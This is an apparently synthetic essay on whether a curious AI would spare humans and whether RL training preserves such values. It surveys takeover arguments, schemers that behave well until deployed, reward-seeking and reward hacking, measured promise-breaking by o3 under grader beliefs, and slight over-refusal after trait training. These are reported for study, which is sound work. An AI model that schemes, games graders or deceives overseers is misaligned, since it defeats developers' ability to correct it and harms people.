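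Alexander's second objection is that interest runs out. He writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning. The reply about novelty is stronger for humans than for rats, because human culture accumulates. But that reply would have to stay strong for as long as the AI lasts, and Alexander expects that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, even sentient lizard-people would seem more interesting than humans.

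He also doubts that an AI would study humans by leaving them alone. It might scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations that take little computing power, perhaps as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity. An AI that values novelty would have a reason to avoid the crudest simulations, because leaving out most of what people think and feel would also leave out most of what they invent. Real humans also have the advantage that they already exist and the AI doesn't have to run them. But the AI needs only enough accuracy to learn what it wants to know, and that could be far less than a person would need to survive being scanned and simulated.

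Alexander's most extreme example is an AI that replaces humans with random noise because noise is more complex. This is a fair description of what maximising prediction error would lead to, but an AI that maximised information gain or compression progress would have little interest in noise. His more general worry, that most formal definitions of curiosity have some maximum that people would find very boring, doesn't depend on noise. For example, he suggests that if the least predictable thing about us turned out to be how fingerprints form, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

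### Better uses of the same matter

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general version of Patel's objection to Musk in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even a superintelligence that valued fascination could find more fascinating uses for the matter and energy that humans need, such as building other minds to study. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they apply the same reasoning to an AI that cares about truth above all else. Happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths, so this AI would also be lethal.

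This argument holds if at least one alternative is more interesting than humans, however interesting humans are. Yudkowsky and Soares do not calculate how interesting the best possible mind would be, and nobody knows how to. But humans evolved under pressure to reproduce, not to interest an observer, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if no other design were more interesting.

Humans' one advantage over any invented replacement is that they can't be recovered once they are gone. Suppose the AI would lose 50 years of learning from humans by destroying humanity, and the replacement would provide 1% more learning per year than humans do. The AI would break even after 50 ÷ 0.01 = 5,000 years. A patient AI that expected to last for millions of years would replace humans, but an impatient one might not. If it valued each year's learning 1% less than the previous year's, all the replacement's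 extra learning would be worth only about one year of learning from humans today, far less than the 50 years it would lose.

The loss would also be smaller if the AI kept good records. Some people have suggested that a superintelligence would study human history for clues about what aliens might be like. But humans would then be useful as a means of learning about aliens, and the AI might need only data for that. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that valued humans as historical relics might preserve their brains in amber or keep a digital file of how their atoms had been arranged.

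Novelty therefore helps the proposal only if humans produce more of it than any replacement would. A replacement society of artificial minds could presumably write books and invent things too.

### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

An AI could harm people in these ways without any dislike of them, because its objective simply does not mention their welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission is dangerous. They modelled a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective covers only some of them. Their assumptions are:

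- The human cares about L attributes and prefers more of each one.
- A shared limit applies to all of them, and increasing any attribute uses up some of it.
- The robot's objective increases with each attribute that it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L.
- The robot keeps optimising until its objective approaches the highest value it can reach, or grows without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, so it would not have finished optimising.

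The second theorem describes how far the human's utility can fall. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact.) Then, for any incomplete objective and any *u*, however low, optimisation eventually brings the human's utility down to *u* or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

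Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. If none can fall below zero, an algorithm that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1. From other starting points total utility can rise at first and fall later, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, so good early results would not show that the objective was safe.

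A curious AI's objective includes learning but leaves out people's health, freedom and survival. The theorems don't settle whether such an AI would harm people, because the assumption about the shared limit implies that the robot can always get a little more of what it wants by giving up a little of something else. Musk argues that an AI would learn less if it harmed humanity, which implies that a curious AI could not always make that trade. If living, flourishing people were essential to learning, the theorems would not apply. The argument from better uses of matter is a reason to think that they are not essential, in which case the theorems can be used to work out how far the damage would go.

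Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to prevent the damage. The robot could keep every attribute that its objective leaves out unchanged, which is hard when nobody can list them all. Or the human could keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. Musk does not expect humans to keep control of superintelligent systems, so his proposal can't rely on revising the objective later.

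### Whether a small concern for humans is enough

An objective that gives humans a little weight is very different from one that leaves them out. An AI that cared about humans very little might still leave Earth all of its sunlight, because it would give up only about a billionth of the sunlight in space, by Schmidhuber's estimate.

How little depends on how the AI values additional resources. Let *h* be the share of resources that humans get and *w* the weight that the AI puts on them, with the remaining weight on its other goals. If value grows in proportion to resources, the AI maximises:

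w·h + (1 − w)(1 − h)

Each additional unit for humans adds *w* and loses 1 − *w*. Whenever *w* is below 1/2, the loss is greater than the gain, so humans get nothing, and a weight of 49% leaves them no better off than a weight of zero.

Now suppose that each doubling of resources is worth the same amount, as when a second million pounds matters less to someone than the first. The AI then maximises:

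w·ln h + (1 − w)·ln(1 − h)

At the maximum, w/h = (1 − w)/(1 − h), so humans' share, h, equals their weight, w. The AI always gives them something, because ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero.

There are many possibilities between these two. If value grows with the square root of resources, h/(1 − h) equals the square of w/(1 − w). With a weight of one in a thousand, the results are:

| How value grows with resources | Humans' share when w = 0.001 |
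|---|---|
| In proportion | Nothing |
| With the square root | About a millionth |
| With the logarithm | A thousandth |

Even a millionth would be about a thousand times the sunlight that Earth receives now. Humans could also survive under an AI whose other goals grow in proportion to resources, if it cared only about whether humanity survived and not about how much humanity had. Suppose survival takes a share *m* and counts for the full weight *w*. The AI pays for it whenever *w* is greater than (1 − w)·m. If *m* is a billionth, a weight of slightly more than a billionth is enough. (A rival that spent nothing on humans might still outgrow this AI, which is a separate problem.)

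Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has made the best-known case that an AI might have such a weight. He argues that it would only have to care slightly about what weaker beings that already exist want for themselves, and would not need to share human values in general. Many people care in this way even about animals that can do nothing for them, so it is at least possible for a mind to do so. A commenter on *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, who cites Christiano, adds that evolution selected people only for passing on their genes, but many still want children for their own sake. That is close to what evolution selected for, even though evolution had no foresight and AI developers have some.

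Yudkowsky answers that taking few resources is not a reason to do something. A billionaire does not give $77 to everyone who asks, although he would never notice the loss. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the size of space is enough to keep humans safe, because if *w* is zero, humans get nothing under any of these formulas. It doesn't refute Christiano's claim that *w* may be slightly above zero, since billionaires do give money to causes they care about.

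Soares doubts that an AI would give any weight to the wishes of existing weaker beings, since this is only one of an enormous number of things it could care about a little. He thinks humans developed kindness through a particular evolutionary history that AIs don't share, so there is little reason to expect the same concern in them. *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* argues similarly that training finds whatever simple goal works, and that only a tiny fraction of simple goals resemble human values. One commenter replies that near misses are common when someone is aiming. A spacecraft sent to Mars may miss, but it is far more likely to pass near Mars than one launched at random. One response in the post's defence is that an AI might only appear to be aimed at the intended values until its developers deployed it.

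I find no way to put a reliable number on *w* from these arguments.

### Concern for humans in a form they would not want

Even if the weight is large enough, the AI might care about something close to humans rather than the people alive now. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, the result would probably be horrible. People are fond of dogs, but have bred some to have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. An AI with far more power than dog breeders could change humans far more.

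Soares makes the same point about slight kindness. An AI with a small concern for humans might satisfy it by replacing people with a version of humanity it liked better, and they might object to that as strongly as to being killed. Christiano replies that this isn't what kindness normally means. Someone trying to help a group of animals will usually try something else if they see that the animals hate the help. If the AI cares about what people themselves want, their objections give it a reason to stop.

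Curiosity gives an AI no such reason, because an experiment can be just as informative when its subjects object. The formulas for *h* determine what share of its resources the AI devotes to humans, but not how it uses that share. A thousandth of the solar system's resources would be ample for ten billion people to live as they liked. An AI that reserved this share out of interest in humans could still use all of it for tanks, control groups and simulations.

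## Predict whether training will weaken the value

A value that people would welcome even at its maximum still has to survive training. Companies first train a language model to imitate a vast amount of text (pretraining), then train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). RL can weaken a value even if the reward is unrelated to it, because outputs that express the value may happen to score slightly worse than others.

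### How one training step changes a trait

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average level of a trait from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that the same equation describes a step of RL. The population is everything a model might write in reply to its prompts, and a training step is like a new generation, in which some of these outputs become more common and others rarer.

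Let *s* be how strongly an output shows the trait, and let *w* be the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. An output with w = 1.04 has become 4% more likely. E is an average over outputs, weighted by their old probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so E(w) is always 1. If s′ is the output's trait score after the step, the new average of the trait is E(w·s′), and the change is:

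E(w·s′) − E(s) = [E(w·s) − E(w)·E(s)] + E[w·(s′ − s)]

The first bracket on the right is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *s*, which gives the Price equation:

change in the trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w·(s′ − s)]

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if outputs that show more of the trait gain probability, and negative if they lose it. The other part, the transmission term, measures how much the trait changes within the outputs themselves. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

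Suppose half of a model's outputs show curiosity, and a training step multiplies the probability of each curious output by *w* = 0.96 and of each other output by *w* = 1.04. If *s* is 1 for curious outputs and 0 for the rest, E(w·s) is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 and E(w)·E(s) is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The covariance is therefore −0.02, and the share of curious outputs falls from 50% to 48% in one step.

For a trait that each output either has or lacks, the selection term has a simpler form:

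change in q = q(1 − q)(w₁ − w₀)

Here q is the share of outputs with the trait, and w₁ and w₀ are the average values of *w* for outputs with and without it. A difference of 0.08 between w₁ and w₀ changes q by 2 percentage points if half the outputs have the trait, but by less than a tenth of a point if 1% or 99% do. A nearly universal trait therefore changes slowly at first, but small changes add up. If w₁/w₀ stays at 0.96/1.04, the trait takes about 57 steps to fall from 99% to 50%, and another 57 to fall to 1%.

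Training changes the probabilities of the answers, not of the prompts, so *w* also averages 1 for each prompt separately. Selection therefore works only among answers to the same prompt, and the total change is the average of the changes on each prompt. For example, suppose exploring helps a model find bugs in code (w₁ − w₀ = 0.04) but wastes time in arithmetic (w₁ − w₀ = −0.12). If the two tasks are equally common and the model explores in half its outputs on each, exploring rises by 1 percentage point on the first and falls by 3 on the second, for an average fall of 1 point. Curiosity could therefore spread or die out depending on the mixture of tasks.

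### Traits that change by accident

A trait can spread without causing higher reward. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in AI "trait hitchhiking", in which RL strengthens or weakens a trait that the reward doesn't target.

They first simulated a simple system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but they also gave some answers a second trait, which they made either more or less common among good answers. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common in the system's answers if it went with good quality and less common if it went with poor quality.

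They then tested a kind of flattery in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and the prompt included a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They made the suggestion correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and also trained models with no suggestions. They trained each version three times, with 100 updates per run, 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

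To measure flattery, they asked 512 other questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They compared how often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested the other wrong answer. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with less accurate suggestions, or none, had almost no tendency to follow them. The Price equation's estimate of the total change, averaged over the three runs, was always within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the suggestion completely determines the answer.

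"Flattery" may be too strong a word for this, because the model may have learned only that suggestions were useful evidence. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sum doubles its score by following a suggestion that is right half the time. But an honest model could become a flatterer by accident in the same way, if its users are usually right.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while they trained it on arithmetic word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, and chose 15 features: five associated with correct answers before training, five with wrong answers and five with neither. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active, while the other five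 changed little. Most of the change happened in about the first five of the 20 updates, although the model's answers kept improving. The equation's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes from step to step.

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the Price equation is true by definition. The researchers needed the models from both before and after the update to calculate *w*, so they were explaining a change that had already happened. They describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them. The better evidence for prediction is that a feature's link with reward before training generally showed which way the feature would move. A developer could test curiosity the same way, by collecting several answers to each training prompt and checking whether the more curious ones score higher or lower. They would need to repeat the check, since the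 link can change as the model learns.

The transmission term is a bigger problem for values than for flattery, because a model could keep producing the same exploratory outputs while its reason for producing them changed from interest to reward. No measure of the text would show this change. Soubki and colleagues made the term zero in their internal test by freezing the network layers they were measuring, but they admit this may be impractical in real training.

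### Which motives training favours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the idea of selection to the reasons behind a model's behaviour. It describes a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to reinforce it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the model predicts will lead to a certain result, such as passing a test.

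The essay argues that three kinds of motivation could do as well as possible in a simple form of RL:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to it. The main example is a reward-seeker, which works out what the grader will score highly and does that.
- **Schemers** want something that being selected would help them get later. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips might behave well in training so that the company would deploy it.
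- **Mixtures of narrower motivations**, which the essay calls "kludges", produce the right behaviour in each situation for a different reason. A model might care about passing tests when there are tests and about sounding polite when there are none.

Curiosity could survive in two of these forms. It could be one motivation in a mixture if enough of the training tasks rewarded exploration. It could also be the goal of a schemer, an AI that wanted to investigate the universe for millions of years and behaved however its graders liked until it was free to do so. Training wouldn't weaken this AI's curiosity, but its developers would have lost the ability to correct it. If its curiosity was bad for humans, the developers might find out only after deploying the AI.

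The motivations developers intend are usually not the ones training favours most, because the reward is usually flawed. Suppose models are trained to write code that passes 100 tests, three of which are wrong. A model motivated to write correct code will pass 97, while one motivated to pass the tests will pass all 100. Training then favours the second motivation, although the developers intended the first. According to the essay, such flaws will probably become harder to avoid as companies train models on more difficult tasks.

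Training can work against curiosity as an end even if the reward measures task success perfectly. In the earlier digging example, the AI that likes digging loses 1 on average whenever it spends 6 to look for something with an expected value of 5. The AI that investigates only as a means skips those searches. If the reward measures what each AI has left at the end, training will favour the second one, unless it is bad at judging when to investigate, like the simulated bird looking for worms.

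### Why a less fit value can survive

Selection only changes the odds between motivations, so the result also depends on where they start and how long training lasts. If one motivation gains on another by the same factor *r* at every step, then after *n* steps:

odds of the fitter motivation = starting odds × rⁿ

Suppose a model acts out of curiosity 1,000 times as often as it acts to please the grader, and each training step reduces that ratio by 1%. After 300 steps, the model still acts out of curiosity about 50 times as often. The two motives become equally common after about 700 steps.

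*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point by comparing selection to the way evidence changes beliefs. A theory that fits the evidence slightly worse can still be the most likely one if it was much more plausible to begin with. According to the essay, even dangerously capable AIs are unlikely to behave in ways that maximize reward, because training will not last long enough or search widely enough. Many current models probably finish RL without learning cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

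Several other things affect the starting odds, and they don't all favour the same motivation. Pretraining gives a model many examples of people who are curious or kind, and developers can make the motivations they want especially prominent. A general motivation such as reward-seeking may be simpler for a network to represent than hundreds of separate habits, but a habit is quicker to act on than a chain of reasoning about graders. Many different goals could produce a schemer, because almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to scheme. But a schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward might gradually become a reward-seeker, because it never uses the rest of its motivation. The essay gives no way to combine these effects, so it mostly predicts the direction of a change rather than its size.

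Companies also test models before releasing them and change their training if they dislike the results. Behaviour that raises a model's reward may therefore make developers reject it. For example, a company could offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and its developers would then try to train this tendency out of it. An AI that wanted lasting influence would refuse, so this kind of testing could remove reward-seekers and leave influence-seeking AIs, which are harder to detect.

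*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises that training can only select from what a model tries. If a model never solves a problem out of interest in the answer, RL can't reinforce that interest. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies mathematically how a model's starting point affects RL, and describes a "rich-get-richer" effect. Practice can produce this effect, because a model that usually works in a curious way gets better at it, and the resulting success makes curiosity more common still. Developers who want curiosity to last therefore have a reason to establish it before RL begins.

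### How varied tasks could favour reward-seeking

A model trained on a single task has little need to think about graders, because it can just learn what works. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to ask when this stops being true. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it does not. The expected reward is then:

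R = p·S + (1 − p)·L

Here *p* is the probability that the model reasons about reward, *S* is its average score when it does, and *L* is its average score when it does not. RL makes reasoning about reward more common when *S* is greater than *L*. Both scores improve with practice, but *p* is tiny at first, so the model gets almost all its practice without reasoning about reward, which raises *L*. If *L* catches up with *S* quickly enough, reward-seeking never becomes common.

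Training on more tasks can change the result if a trick for solving one task doesn't help with the next, but thinking about what the grader will reward helps with both. The model then has to learn a new trick for each task, while every task reinforces reward-seeking. Above some number of tasks, which the post calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking outcompetes the tricks. The critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. In the simulations, each tenfold reduction in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the critical diversity by roughly the same factor.

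The post's author warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model assumes that getting better at a task in one way does not help with doing it the other way, which is probably false. It also treats reward-seeking as a single trait that an attempt either has or lacks. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks but is not reward-seeking, so transfer alone does not distinguish good motives from bad ones.

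That comment gives some hope for curiosity, which could also be useful in many tasks. If investigating unfamiliar things usually increased reward, varied training might make curiosity stronger. But a competent reward-seeker would investigate only when doing so increased reward, so it would score at least as well. Curiosity would need some other advantage, such as being more common at the start of training or needing less computation. An interest in humans would be less likely to survive, because it doesn't help with tasks that don't involve people.

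Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more general theory, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. The Price equation gives only the size of the change in a trait, but a developer who wants to prevent that change also has to know its cause. The researchers tested their theory on several RL set-ups and models. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This effect is in the same direction as in *Physics of RL*, and it matters because companies want their models to handle a wide range of tasks.

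### Reward-seeking in o3 but not in Olmo 3

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe. One copy of a model is trained on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite, and a second copy is trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The size and direction of any difference in the copies' behaviour show whose preferences the model follows.

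The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified the right group, although the model trained to please users sometimes still favoured graders.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The invented documents covered harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law. When the documents set two of the other groups against each other, the results changed much less during training, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to anyone's preferences. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain on the other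 two.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
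| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but its honesty also depended more on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. If the same happened to curiosity, a model might explore enthusiastically as long as it thought someone was scoring it for exploring.

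Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reasoning about graders increased in the model's written reasoning over the same RL run. But in their own tests, designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions both discussed graders in about 30% of their attempts. The study's definition of reward-seeking covers both wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it for some other purpose, so the study does not show which was true of o3.

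In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, argues that models now "pretty convergently" become reward-seekers. Meinke distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that considers cheating on a test but refrains because a grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well under supervision, but Meinke expects it to behave badly when it thinks graders are absent or easy to fool.

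vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reports that the effect "did not replicate there". RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. This was a project for a training course, but the author published the code, documents and results, so others can check it.

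The difference may have arisen because OpenAI's run was longer or more varied, in which case *Physics of RL* would predict more reward-seeking. o3 may also have known more about how companies train and grade models, and a model can't try to please a grader it doesn't know exists. The two models also had different habits before RL began. The measurement could be responsible too, because it works only if the model remembers the invented documents while doing its task, and Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall them in some tests.

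Their results on other models also suggest that the effect varies a great deal. They compared two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with versions that RL had taught to cheat. On one feature of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The tendency can therefore be weak in models other than Olmo 3.

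Together, the two studies show that RL can make a model depend more on its grader but does not always do so. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differed in so many ways, the studies cannot show which difference was responsible for the different results. A better experiment would train several copies of the same model with RL on different numbers of tasks, keeping the total amount of training the same. If the copies with more varied tasks became more reward-seeking, that would support the theory directly.

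### How training uses up exploration

No one has measured whether RL removes a language model's curiosity as an end. The closest thing that researchers have measured is the variety of its outputs, which they describe with entropy. If a model gives each possible output a probability *p*, its entropy is:

H = −sum of p × log p

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many outputs, and zero when it always produces the same one. A low-entropy model rarely produces anything new, so RL has few alternatives to reinforce.

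Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy falls sharply early in training unless developers do something to prevent it. They studied 11 models from four families on mathematics and programming tasks. About 94% of the fall in entropy, and 93% of the improvement in performance, came in the first third of training. The relationship between performance *R* and entropy *H* closely followed a simple curve:

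R = −a·e^H + b

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. As entropy falls towards zero, e^H falls towards 1, so performance cannot rise above b − a. In effect, the models gained performance by losing variety, and they stopped improving once they had no variety left.

The Price equation helps to explain why. Let the trait be how surprising an output is, measured by −log p, so that its average is the entropy. This trait has a transmission term, because an output becomes less surprising as the model learns to produce it more often. Putting it into the equation gives:

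change in H = Cov(w, −log p) − D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, which measures how much they differ. D is never negative, so any change to the model's probabilities reduces entropy unless training favours unlikely outputs strongly enough to offset D. Training usually favours likely outputs instead, because a partly trained model's most likely answers also tend to be its best.

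Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, so the entropy of its answers is 0.72 bits. If the common answer is right and training raises its share to 84%, entropy falls to 0.63 bits. If the rare answer is right and training raises its share to 24%, entropy rises to 0.80 bits. Training can therefore increase variety for a while when an unusual approach works, but the variety disappears if training reinforces that approach until the model uses nothing else.

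Newer work has moved from studying variety in answers to studying variety in motives. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* implies that a model could try many solutions but always for the same reason, so RL would have no other motive to reinforce. Entropy would not reveal this, because it measures only how varied the outputs are.

Randomness in a model's outputs is different from valuing discovery for its own sake. Raising a language model's temperature setting makes its outputs more random, but does not make the model curious. A curious system also doesn't have to be random. An agent that always chose the action it had gone longest without trying would explore constantly, although its behaviour would be completely predictable. The fall in entropy shows that RL can reduce exploration when the reward doesn't encourage it. A model that valued discovery for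 its own sake might lose that value in the same way if acting on it lowered the model's score. It might also keep the value while giving the same answer every time.

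## Shape training so that the value is not penalised

A developer who wants a value to last can change what graders reward, what the training prompts ask for, how common the value is before RL starts, and what the model reads about its own character. Researchers have tested all four, though mostly on traits such as honesty rather than curiosity.

### Reward the value directly

The simplest method is to add tasks in which expressing the value earns a higher score. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of this method with fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The researchers used a language model to write realistic conversations that tested each trait in fields such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for grading the answers.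 In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brightened for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. The researchers replaced 5% of one model's usual RL data with these conversations and trained a baseline model for the same amount on the usual data alone.

On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.41 and the trait-trained model 0.61. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently by other researchers or teams, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. Another model, which earned trait rewards only in conversations about health, beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. It scored 0.40 on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher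 score means less cheating, and the baseline scored 0.14.

The rewards, rather than the subjects of the conversations, caused these gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while trait rewards improved seven of them. Fascinating problems alone would therefore probably not make a model curious, and graders would also have to reward curious answers. The trait-trained model became a little more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when compared only on questions that both models had answered.

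The team then tried to undo the training. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser cut the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but cut the trait-trained model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally. Finally, the team trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell:

| Test | Fall for a model with no RL | Fall for the trait-trained model |
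|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the other model, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. This comparison can't show that the trait rewards were responsible, because the other model had no RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might make a model's habits harder to change.

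It is also unclear whether the model acquired the traits as ends in themselves. A reward-seeker would show the same traits whenever it expected a grader to look for them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set. Those 16 tests measured different things from the others, so the smaller gain might be unrelated to whether the model suspected a test.

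*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an independent replication from December 2026, had mixed results. Samyani and Jozdien gave open models 100 steps of RL with their own trait conversations. On GPT-OSS-20B they reproduced the main findings: better trait scores in new fields, better results on alignment tests and more resistance to harmful instructions. The effects were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest that their conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, or that the models already behaved well and had little room to improve. Only the first explanation would be a problem, because developers would then have to keep writing harder conversations and finding better graders as models improve.

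The rest of the RL can also outweigh a small amount of trait training. Suppose each task in the 5% raises curiosity by *d*, each other task lowers it by *c*, and these effects spread to all the model's behaviour. Curiosity grows only if 0.05*d* > 0.95*c*, so *d* must be more than 19 times *c*. Reducing *c* may be easier than making *d* that large.

### Stop the reward from contradicting the instructions

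Much of the harm from a flawed reward comes from the mismatch between what a prompt asks for and what the grader rewards. A model rewarded for code that merely passes the tests can learn to cheat and to disregard what people ask of it. What a model learns on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models that had learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

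Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt rather than the flawed reward. During training, the developer tells the model that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, or even asks for it, so a model that cheats is following its instructions. The developer removes this instruction after training. Two teams published the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. With the line "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts, the finished model almost never used Spanish but still often used capitals. With a line calling the model a "malicious, evil assistant", training on insecure code caused far less misbehaviour in other areas, although the model still wrote insecure code.

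Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the behaviour less surprising, so each example changes the model less. A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and let *p* be its probability of giving the one in the training example. A step of ordinary training on examples then shifts the model's preference towards that answer by an amount proportional to:

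1 − p

If the model would cheat 2% of the time under the normal prompt and 90% of the time when told to, telling it to cheat reduces the shift from 0.98 to 0.10. Tan and colleagues also tested a line that made sense only to a model that knew an invented fact. The line worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found further support for this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*, with one exception. In four of the five cases they checked, lines that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, a version of Qwen 2 that had not learned to follow instructions, no line produced any cheating before training, yet telling the model to cheat still reduced its later cheating. Either the lines changed the probability of cheating too little for the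 change to show up in the answers, or something besides surprise is involved. The method was also sensitive to wording. In a test of flattery, the line "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same line beginning with "Respond".

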